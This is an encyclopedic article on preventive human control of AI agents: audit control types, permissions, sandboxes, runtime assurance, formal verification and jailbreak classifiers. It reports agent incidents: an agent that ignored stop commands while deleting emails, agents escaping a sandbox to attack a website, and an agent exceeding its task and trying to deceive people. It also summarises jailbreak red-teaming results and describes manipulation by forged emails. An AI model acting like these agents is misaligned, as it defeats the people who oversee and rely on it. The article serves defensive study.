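# Preventive human control over AI systems and their algorithms

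## What preventive control means and what it requires

Preventive control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the power to stop a harmful action before it takes effect, rather than detect or repair the harm afterwards. It has become more important as AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools or machines to act over many steps, for example by sending email, editing files, placing orders or moving money. Two parties can have power over an agent. The provider develops the system, or the model inside it, and can change it, while the operator runs it. Sometimes one organisation is both.

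Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent processes a forged email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and prepares a €40,000 transfer to the new account. Months earlier, the provider could have trained and tested the model against forged invoices. The company could have set its payment software to refuse any account that no employee had confirmed, or required a manager to approve every transfer above €10,000. It could have held each transfer for an hour to give a clerk time to cancel it. Somebody could also have cut the agent's access to the bank while the transfer was queued. Once the transfer has gone through, the company can only ask the bank to return the money, which sometimes works, and change the agent to prevent the next forgery from succeeding.

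### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors classify such measures as preventive, detective or corrective controls. Preventive controls make an error or fraud less likely to happen, according to the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026). Examples are approval before a transaction, limits on access, and a division of duties so that nobody handles every phase alone. Detective controls find problems that have already occurred, for instance by comparing bank statements with the books. Corrective controls fix the problem and remove its cause. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* adds that a detective control needs a corrective one to follow it, and calls preventive controls the most effective.

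The New Jersey office disagrees on that last point and calls all three equally important. By contrast, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), in effect from fiscal year 2026, tells federal managers to give priority to preventive measures. The case for GAO's ordering is strong when an action is irreversible, because a detective control can then only detect the loss after it has happened.

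The same control can be both detective and preventive. In the New Jersey office's example, an agency's accounting staff compare the order, invoice and delivery record for purchased goods before the agency pays. The office calls this comparison detective, but it detects a faulty purchase in time to prevent a faulty payment. Calling a measure preventive therefore requires naming the harm and checking that the measure acts before it.

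Writers on AI agents have begun to borrow the scheme. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) labels each measure as prevention or assurance. One preventive measure gives the agent placeholders instead of real data, while a trusted component checks the agent's permissions and inserts the real values. In the payment case, the agent would never hold an account number. Testers who attack the system to see whether it leaks data provide assurance, because they learn how the system behaves but any leak they find remains possible until someone fixes it.

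### Control and oversight

Much AI policy writing calls for "human oversight" without specifying whether the human can stop anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control. They use "control" for technical or managerial measures that act before or during operation, such as a limit in code, a person who must approve, or a shutdown procedure. They use "oversight" for measures that either come after the fact or belong to policy and governance, such as audits, accident reports, liability, and appeals. They draw on research about company boards, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do.

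From this they conclude that oversight can prevent harm only when there is a control to use. In their example, software monitors for anomalies and alerts a person, who must then have some means of intervening. This is almost a point of logic, but it matters because a company can truthfully report that its staff watch an agent around the clock even when none of them has permission to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of interrupting AI agents, includes this situation among its six scenarios of failed stops. The person best placed to act lacks the permissions, and the system has no equivalent of an escalator's red stop button, which anyone nearby can press.

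Other writers use the words differently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), written with Article 14 of the EU AI Act in mind, treats real-time intervention as central to oversight, and an overseer as someone an organisation has prepared and positioned to monitor a running system and intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also treats real-time monitoring, with the power to override, as part of meaningful oversight. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where needed.

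The dispute is narrower than it appears. Manheim and Homewood themselves allow for "active oversight", in which a person watches live and steps in, and they describe that person as using oversight to trigger control. All of these writers agree on what the person needs. Keeping "oversight" for watching, reviewing and governing, and "control" for the means of stopping, is practical because an operator can then say plainly that it has oversight but not control.

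Baum and Laux also distinguish required approvals from vetoes, a distinction that matters more than the choice of words. A payment that requires a manager's approval doesn't leave until the manager approves it, whereas a payment subject to a clerk's veto leaves unless the clerk stops it. Required approval provides no check, however, if the manager approves everything. Baum and Laux describe another arrangement, in which a person sets the bounds beforehand and revises them with experience. For example, a car's emergency brake works too fast for any human veto, but a person can adjust in advance how readily it triggers.

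### Operation and algorithm, operator and provider

Cancelling the forged transfer does not change what led the agent to prepare it. A system's operation is what it does while running: its outputs, actions, calls to software tools and use of resources. Its algorithm is what produces that behaviour, including the program code, the training procedure, the instructions around the model, and the weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they largely determine its behaviour.

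The power to change an AI system does not include the power to stop a particular action, or the reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines an intelligence agency whose AI agent flags bomb threats in chat traffic. Human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged messages and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can then upgrade the agent by fine-tuning it (a further round of training) or rewriting its standing instructions. Those changes improve how it handles later messages but do nothing about a threat it has already missed. A clerk who can veto an AI agent's transfers, by contrast, can stop a payment today, but the agent may prepare the same one tomorrow.

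The two parties hold different levers, roughly as follows when an operator uses a provider's model over a network.

| | Over operation | Over the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Restrict tools and amounts; approve, veto or halt actions; cut access | Rewrite the instructions; switch to another model |
| Provider | Filter requests and outputs; suspend the service | Retrain or fine-tune the model; withdraw a version |

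The operator sees the payment and the supplier but usually cannot access the model's weights. The provider can change the weights but rarely knows that this supplier has banked at the same branch for twenty years. If the provider publishes the weights for anyone to download, it gives up most of its control. Manheim and Homewood note that a developer will generally have no oversight of what others do with an open model, and that other people can remove its safeguards through further training.

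*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes a division of labour along these lines. Developers build the shutdown and override functions and place them outside the agent's own reasoning. Deployers, the document's term for operators, decide how serious an anomaly must be before someone intervenes. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects. This may be the developer, the deployer or a third company that hosts the agent. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that a person's moral responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, a company that blames the clerk for the forged payment has to show that she could have stopped it.

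### Observability and controllability

Engineers had a theory of control long before AI agents existed. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in businesses, credits the mathematician Rudolf Kalman with formalising its two central ideas, observability and controllability. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) defines both. Observability is how much can be learned about a system's true state from measurements. If a system is fully observable, a finite series of measurements can determine its state uniquely. Controllability is how far the available controls can change that state. If a system is fully controllable, a finite series of controls can bring it from its present state to any other.

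A person may be able to observe an AI agent but not control it, like a clerk who sees every pending transfer but has no cancel button. Control can also exist without observation. A clerk who can cut off the agent's bank access but receives only a weekly summary of payments will use that power too late or at random.

Manheim and Homewood note that this theory presupposes a known system and sufficient feedback. They conclude that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible where the context shifts or the system's scope of action is open. This conclusion is too strong for some limits. A €10,000 cap in the payment software holds whatever the agent encounters, because it restricts the payments and not the agent's reasoning. The evidence supports their conclusion more for control exercised through the model itself. *GenCtrl* (2026) applies control theory to generative models, treating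 each as a closed box, and estimates which outputs a user can bring about by varying the input. It found that controllability was fragile and depended on the model, the task and the starting prompt. The method's statistical guarantees also hold only for the set-up that the tester defined. An operator who has tested an instruction such as "never pay unconfirmed accounts" on one model has no guarantee that it will hold on another.

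The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have applied these ideas to AI in a technical specification, TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The specification treats a system as controllable if it can represent its state to a controller and can accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. The controller may be an authorised person or another system. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", a view close to Manheim and Homewood's.

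The specification defines a control point as a part of the interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe. For example, a system is unsafe while nobody knows whether a bank transfer went out. A system is out of control when it can no longer receive or execute workable instructions, even if the cause is only a dropped connection. ISO/IEC also recommend that each state last long enough for people to test it and act on it. A transfer that an agent sends straight to the bank does not meet this recommendation, because it never waits in a queue where a clerk could reach it.

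Handing over control is a separate event from using it. When the clerk takes over from the agent, the agent must release the control points and the clerk must take them up, and during the exchange it may be unclear to either side who is acting. The handover takes time, energy and attention and may interrupt legitimate work, so ISO/IEC ask designers to estimate these effects. They also ask for verification and validation of the controls, with functional tests of whether they work and non-functional tests of properties such as speed. ISO/IEC warn that nobody can list in advance everything a deep-learning model may output, so unidentified states can always exist, and tests of the known states cannot prove anything about them.

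### The timing condition

A control that works can still work too late. The time to intervene is the interval between the first detectable sign of a harmful action and the moment when nobody can prevent its effect any longer. A reactive control prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to intervene.

Suppose the clerk checks the payment queue every thirty minutes, and needs ten minutes to telephone the supplier and one minute to cancel a transfer. In the worst case, she cancels it forty-one minutes after it enters the queue. Holding transfers for an hour gives her enough time even then, while half an hour is too short. Without a hold, she cannot stop a transfer, however alert she is.

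Each term can fail on its own. Two scenarios in *The Law of Stop* show this. In one, an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations, so detection comes too late. In the other, a pilot on an unstable approach does not use the mandatory procedure for breaking off the landing, so the decision never comes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts a real case in which the third term failed. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She noticed and decided to stop it at once, but repeated stop commands from her phone did not halt it. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process there, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Whether a person can act depends on more than reaction speed, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists authority, skill, willingness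 and awareness of the situation among the conditions.

The time to act also has to include the time the system takes to become safe after somebody presses the button, as John McDermid points out in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). A self-driving car may need some tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port.

Adding an AI supervisor does not necessarily make the response faster. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) reports measurements on a system that protects users of shared radio spectrum from interference. With an AI agent in the loop, the system took a median of 73.74 seconds to detect, decide, act and verify, against a design deadline of 200 milliseconds. A pre-computed protective response needed 0.14 milliseconds of computation to reach its decision. The comparison rests on ten trials, and the 73.74 seconds include verification,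 which does not count against the deadline. These limitations matter little, because the median is more than 300 times the deadline.

If the sum is too large, people can shorten the left side, drop part of the sequence, or lengthen the right side by adding a hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards need no detection at all. The rule against unconfirmed accounts, for example, blocks the forged transfer without anyone having to recognise the forgery. A gate also avoids the condition, because the payment waits until the manager decides, but this causes delay. McDermid argues that if no arrangement gives people the time, knowledge and skill to override a system, human control moves back to the decision whether to let it operate, and that decision then needs more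 evidence.

### Measuring efficiency, reliability and auditability

Operators want preventive control to be efficient, reliable and auditable, but no one can check whether it is until each term is defined by a number or a procedure. Suppose the paying agent makes 10,000 payments a day, ten of them fraudulent, and an automatic check catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the honest payments. Each day, the check will stop nine frauds, miss one, and hold about a hundred honest payments.

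Efficiency concerns the cost and delay that the control adds to each action. If a clerk spends three minutes on each held payment, the check takes about five and a half hours of work a day, and late payments can also mean lost discounts and goodwill. Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, teams should justify the latency, cost, complexity and failure modes of every added control layer against the purpose of the service. *AIR* (2026), a system for handling incidents in the middle of an agent's task, shows that such delays can be measured step by step. Deciding whether an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the total running time, while containing and repairing it typically took about as long as the task itself. *AIR* also suggests reducing the overhead by moving detection out of the agent's main loop. The agent can then continue during the check, which is acceptable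 for a draft email but defeats the purpose of checking an irreversible transfer.

Measuring reliability requires two error rates, missed harms and false stops, because a designer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. A control that blocks every payment misses no fraud but stops every legitimate payment. The frequency of fraud also matters. In the example, only about one held payment in twelve is fraudulent, so the clerk will spend most of her day confirming that nothing is wrong. For missed harms, Manheim and Homewood offer a formula, coverage × detection × remediation. If 95 per cent of frauds pass through the check, the check recognises 90 per cent of those, and the clerk cancels 80 per cent of the recognised ones in time, the company prevents about 68 per cent, even though each step succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. To measure prevention, remediation must count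 only harms stopped before they take effect, so refunds are excluded. The formula omits false stops, which must be measured separately.

A control is auditable if an outsider can confirm that it worked. As the New Jersey office describes it, internal audit performs no controls itself but checks whether they exist, suit their purpose and operate. Manheim and Homewood ask for public or externally reviewed documentation of what each measure covers and how it can fail, and argue that without it nobody can tell a real safeguard from "safety-washing". Preventive control is hard to audit because when it succeeds, nothing happens. A year without fraudulent payments may mean that the check works, or that nobody attempted fraud. The reviewer therefore needs a record of the actions the control blocked, and permission to submit forged invoices to see whether it blocks them.

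Current systems score poorly even on the first of those needs. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) applied a rule-based auditability score to existing agents. Coding agents had the highest mean score, 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents had the lowest, 21.0. Many of the agents had real authority but too little logging or change tracking for anyone to reconstruct an incident reliably. The score measures whether suitable records and safeguards exist, which is an easier standard than showing that a control stopped what it should have.

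## Limits enforced before an action takes effect

A limit such as the €10,000 cap on transfers applies after an AI system proposes an action and before the software or machine carries it out. The action goes ahead only if it passes a check. Engineers build the check in three main ways. Permissions and sandboxes restrict what a software agent can reach. Runtime assurance, which developed in aviation and industrial control, adds a simple, trusted component that overrides dangerous commands from a complex controller. Learned filters are AI models trained to recognise harmful text or actions.

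A permission check may only have to compare an account number with a list, whereas a brake monitor has to use some physics and a filter has to assess the meaning of content. In general, a check that takes more into account can catch more kinds of harm, but it is harder to prove that it will.

### Permissions and sandboxes for software agents

Computer security has long relied on least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. A sandbox applies this rule by confining a program to a closed environment, where it can reach only the files, machines and networks that somebody has chosen to open to it.

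Government agencies adapted both ideas to AI agents in 2026. Five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom helped to write the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced its release on 1 May. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then published advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes this advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. In a statement on such incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

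Both sets of advice begin with what the agent should be allowed to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop the task instead. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and what it must never do, before they choose controls.

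The check works on requests. Suppose the paying agent asks the company's bank software to send €4,000 to a supplier and includes proof of its identity. The software checks the agent's identity and credential, compares the action with a list of permitted ones, and looks up whether this kind of action needs a person's approval. It then allows, refuses or holds the payment.

The identity has to belong to that agent alone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of known agents, and refusing any agent or key not on the register. If the agent logs in as the clerk, the bank software cannot set a lower limit for it than for her, and the company cannot block either one without blocking both.

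A credential is a key or token that gives access to a service. The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete, so a stolen token would stop working at that point. They also want the system to issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. The NCSC counts every key and logged-in session the agent can reach as part of the agent's "blast radius", the damage that could follow if it malfunctioned or somebody took it over. One remedy Turner reports is a proxy, an intermediary program that adds the credential to the outgoing request so that the agent never holds it.

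An allowlist lists what is permitted, and the system blocks everything else. The May guidance applies allowlists to tools, down to the approved version of each. The NCSC applies them to network connections, which it says should be closed by default where possible. It grades network restrictions on four levels, from full internet access to no external connection, with the model running on local machines. Where internet access is necessary and an allowlist cannot give enough control, a proxy can hold any connection outside the agreed bounds until a person approves it. The paying agent needs to reach only the mail server, the invoice archive and the bank. If no other connections are open, it cannot upload the company's accounts to a stranger's website, even if an email persuades it to try.

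Some permitted actions still need human approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls for it before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records, because mistakes in these actions are damaging or hard to undo. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval by rating each for impact, likelihood and reversibility. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until someone has reviewed them.

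It also matters when permissions are checked. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support system checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component from another company, and the system keeps relying on the earlier decision. The attacker can therefore use account functions that should have required a fresh check, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request separately closes this gap but adds some delay to every request.

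An instruction in the agent's prompt is not an enforced limit, because the model may not follow it. When an agent works for a long time, its software also compresses the earlier part of the record to make room, and may drop a constraint. Turner reports that the NCSC therefore advises repeating critical instructions, but warns against relying on prompts alone or on the model's built-in safeguards.

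#### Where permissions fail

A permission check establishes only whether an agent is allowed to take an action, so it can let through actions the agent should not take. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent with broad write access to company computers, which it needs to install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, although the insider is not permitted to delete them. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy. It is also hard to detect afterwards, because the records show a trusted agent doing something it was allowed to do.

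Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. If the paying agent could also edit the supplier register, a forged email might lead it to confirm the new account and then pay it, and the rule against unconfirmed accounts would not prevent the payment. The agencies recommend separating the roles of coordinating, reading and acting, much as auditors divide duties between employees. They also recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges.

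A sandbox can also fail because its own software has flaws. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports in its *Cyber roundup* that OpenAI agents in a security test escaped through a flaw in the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026.

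A limit can work as designed and still allow too much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an agent internet access for a cyber test, and the agent went beyond its task and tried to deceive people outside the test, one of whom refused its request. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because the testers had granted the access deliberately.

The official advice is backed by long experience with ordinary computer systems, but it includes little data on how much each control reduces harm from agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that gaps in existing evaluations make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Narrow permissions can still be justified without such evaluations. An agent with no network route to the bank cannot send a transfer, and an engineer can confirm this by examining the network, without testing the model.

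### Runtime assurance for machines

A list works when somebody can write down the forbidden actions in advance. For a moving machine this is often impossible, because whether a command is safe depends on the situation. Accelerating is safe on an empty road but dangerous ten metres behind a stationary lorry. Runtime assurance therefore checks each command against the state of the machine.

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which today might be a neural network, runs the machine in normal operation. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor uses the machine's current state and the complex controller's proposed command to check whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety if the command went through.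 If so, the monitor passes the command on; otherwise, the backup takes over.

This design is attractive because nobody has to verify the neural network. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, in which a secondary controller based on the well-tried control laws of the older 747 backed up a new, more sophisticated one. A related system on the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, overrides a human. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and, when the pilot has almost no time left to act, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

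#### When the monitor has to act

The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to prevent the harm. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b stops in a distance of v²/2b. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², this comes to 400/16 = 25 metres. If the backup can only brake, the monitor must therefore switch to it while the lorry is at least 25 metres ahead.

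Any delay before braking adds distance travelled at full speed. If the computer takes 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 metres, so the monitor must switch at 27 metres. If the backup is a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and brake, the car travels another 54 metres, so the monitor must switch at 79 metres. At that distance, it would raise frequent false alarms, handing control to the driver for obstacles that the car's own controller was about to avoid. Switching later would reduce the false alarms but leave the driver too little distance to stop.

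#### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and rewarding good results. This is a problem when one bad action can wreck the equipment, so they added a component, called a shield, that blocks unsafe actions during training as well as in use.

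To build a shield, engineers supply a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings can make any move the model allows. It computes the safe set, which contains the situations from which the system can follow the rule indefinitely, whichever of those moves the surroundings make. During operation, the shield uses the current situation either to give the learner a list of actions that stay within the safe set, or to replace the learner's own choice if it would leave the set.

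One of the paper's examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve has to stay in each position for at least three time steps. The shield therefore has to forbid opening the valve when the tank is nearly full, because at least three steps of inflow must follow. A simpler limit that closed the valve only when the tank was full could be too late if the valve had just opened. A shield differs from a list of forbidden actions because it takes these later effects into account. This also makes shields require a lot of computation, since the number of situations multiplies with every detail engineers add to the model.

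#### Control barrier functions

For machines that move continuously, control engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a quantity h that measures the safety margin. It is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The check requires that every command satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. While h is large, the margin may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinkage approaches zero as well. A machine that starts with a margin of h₀ will still have at least h₀e^(−αt) after time t, and that number is always positive.

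In the braking example, a natural choice for the margin is the distance to the lorry minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/2b. If the car accelerates at a rate a, with negative values for braking, then d shrinks at rate v while the braking distance grows at rate va/b. Together these give dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Putting this into the condition shows that the car may accelerate at no more than b(αh/v − 1). With α set at 0.5 per second, a car doing 20 m/s faces these limits:

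| Distance to the lorry | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 85 m | 60 m | +4 m/s² |
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

At 65 metres the car may keep its speed but not increase it, and at 45 metres it must brake at half strength or harder. If the condition forbids the complex controller's command, the filter sends the nearest permitted command instead. The car therefore begins to slow early and gently, whereas a plain Simplex switch would brake only at the last moment, and at full strength. A smaller α makes the car more cautious and slower to arrive.

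#### The guarantee and the model

These methods prove that the machine stays safe if it behaves as the equations describe. In the example, the equations assumed that the brakes could slow the car at 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor waits until 25 metres to brake, the car hits the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Even on a dry road, the car would hit the lorry at nearly 6 m/s if the designer forgot the 0.1-second delay. The lorry might also roll backwards. If a camera misses the lorry, the monitor calculates an ample distance to the next vehicle it can detect.

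Designers can guard against bad conditions by assuming the worst case. If they assume braking of 4 m/s², the car is safe on the wet road too, but it keeps twice the distance it needs on dry roads. If they assume ice, with braking of perhaps 1 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 200 metres and the car is hardly usable in a town. Each hazard included in the model reduces performance somewhat, and the system has no protection against hazards that nobody thought of.

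The backup also needs a safe state to reach. A car can stop, and the paying agent can hold the payment, which is nearly as good because a late payment seldom does lasting damage. Stopping is riskier for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, since it may leave the records split between two systems. Runtime assurance for such an agent would require someone to design a safe stopping point for every stage of the work.

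### Extending the guarantee

Some researchers want to apply this kind of proof to much more than brakes and valves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The brake monitor is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is that h never becomes negative, and its proof is the derivation above.

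They argue that a tester can try only some of the situations a system will meet, while a proof covers every situation the world model describes. The proof need only give an upper bound on the probability of harm, which would already be far more than developers can offer for today's large models. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. A powerful AI system that people don't trust could therefore write the world model and the proof. People would then inspect the world model themselves and use a simple program to check the proof. Outside experts could also dispute a world model written for people to read, which is hardly possible with billions of weights.

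The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme's central idea is a "gatekeeper" for a particular field, such as balancing an electricity grid. AI systems would help experts write the models and proofs, and the gatekeeper would let through only actions that come with a valid guarantee. A grid is a good place to start because engineers already describe it with equations and agree on much of what counts as failure.

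Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the main objection to formal verification. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. For the harms that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, nobody has a model of the human body that would support a strong proof, or the measurements such a model would need. Better AI might find proofs faster, but it wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

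The specification raises a similar difficulty because nobody has a formula for "the user comes to no harm", although "the car does not touch the lorry" is easy to formalise. A capable system that searches for the best permitted action may also exploit whatever the model leaves out, so errors that would rarely matter in ordinary use become likely to matter.

Defenders can reply that the world model may be deliberately vague. It can cover several theories at once and give wide ranges for unknowns, and the system can fall back on a safe backup when events no longer fit any of those theories. This meets the objection in principle, but with enough uncertainty in the model, the verifier can approve almost nothing useful.

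The proposal looks strongest in environments that people have built, especially software. Mathematicians and engineers have proved that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware works correctly. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, sees a need for research into proving that supposedly low-risk automated actions really are low-risk. He asks whether AI could analyse a program and show exactly which network calls it could ever make. If it could, the analysis would be a much firmer basis for an allowlist than an administrator's guess.

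Engineers could prove that the software for supplier payments never sends money to an account missing from the register, but not that a registered account belongs to the supplier. Checking this depends on a telephone call, a signature and the honesty of whoever answered.

### Learned filters

Developers train models to make judgments that lists and equations cannot, such as whether a message would help someone make a chemical weapon. The resulting filter, or classifier, scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful and blocks any whose score passes a threshold.

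*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The developers first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. On chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. A language model then generates many examples of permitted and forbidden content. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples to add variety, and the classifiers are then trained on the results. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

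In the 2025 design, an input classifier checks the user's request and an output classifier checks the model's answer as it appears. After each token (a fragment of text about the length of a short word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops it if that likelihood is too high. The user may already have read the beginning by then, so the method prevents harm only if the dangerous part comes later. During testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

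#### False refusals and added computation

Sharma and colleagues found that the version of their filter made for everyday use increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Their most impressive test of strength used an earlier prototype, which refused far more harmless requests. In that test, 405 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat the filter, for prizes of up to $15,000. None obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. This result does not show that the later version, with its low refusal rate, would have withstood the same effort.

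Anthropic's researchers have since reduced both drawbacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. This initial change required about 50 per cent more computation than the older design.

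The researchers reduced the extra computation by filtering in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a better classifier that needs more. Because the first classifier does not refuse anything itself, it can err toward flagging too much. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing and turns it into a probability. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens so that one odd word does not cause a whole answer to be flagged. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

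| System | Testing effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-classifier design | 695,000 queries | 13 | about 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 queries | 5 | about 0.19 |
| Final system, with probes | over 1,700 hours | lowest rate of the four | under 0.025 |

The reported reduction in computation, more than fortyfold, is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older design, it is closer to twenty-sevenfold, which is still large. Part of the reduction came from newer underlying models and more efficient engineering, so an operator who copied only the two-stage idea would see a smaller one.

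The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges in a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without affecting the answers. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, compared with 3,800 additional refusals per million at the 2025 rate, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The newer figure is an upper limit on the share of this traffic that would be wrongly refused. The true share is probably lower, because some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful.

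#### Misses

Missed harms are harder to count, because nobody knows how many harmful requests real traffic contains. Sharma and colleagues instead used a prepared set of attempts to get harmful answers, none of which were in the classifiers' training data. The model refused more than 95 per cent of them with the classifiers and 14 per cent without. Up to one in twenty attempts succeeded despite the classifiers, and a determined attacker can try many times.

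Cunningham and colleagues instead counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older design had about 0.019 of these per thousand queries and the exchange classifier about 0.009. The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. At the older design's rate, they would have expected about four, and would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The evidence for the two-stage system is somewhat firmer, because testers found five vulnerabilities where the old rate implies about eleven, but the researchers had changed the questions and the prizes by then.

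Four attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the prize programme got the two-stage system to answer every question in nearly full detail, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts without such a failure. All of these tests come from the company that built the filters, and they show how much harder the filters make an attack, but not that no attack exists.

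#### Filters for tool calls

A filter can check an agent's tool calls the same way it checks text. It takes the proposed call and the conversation that led to it as input, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests a similar check, in which a second agent compares new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out.

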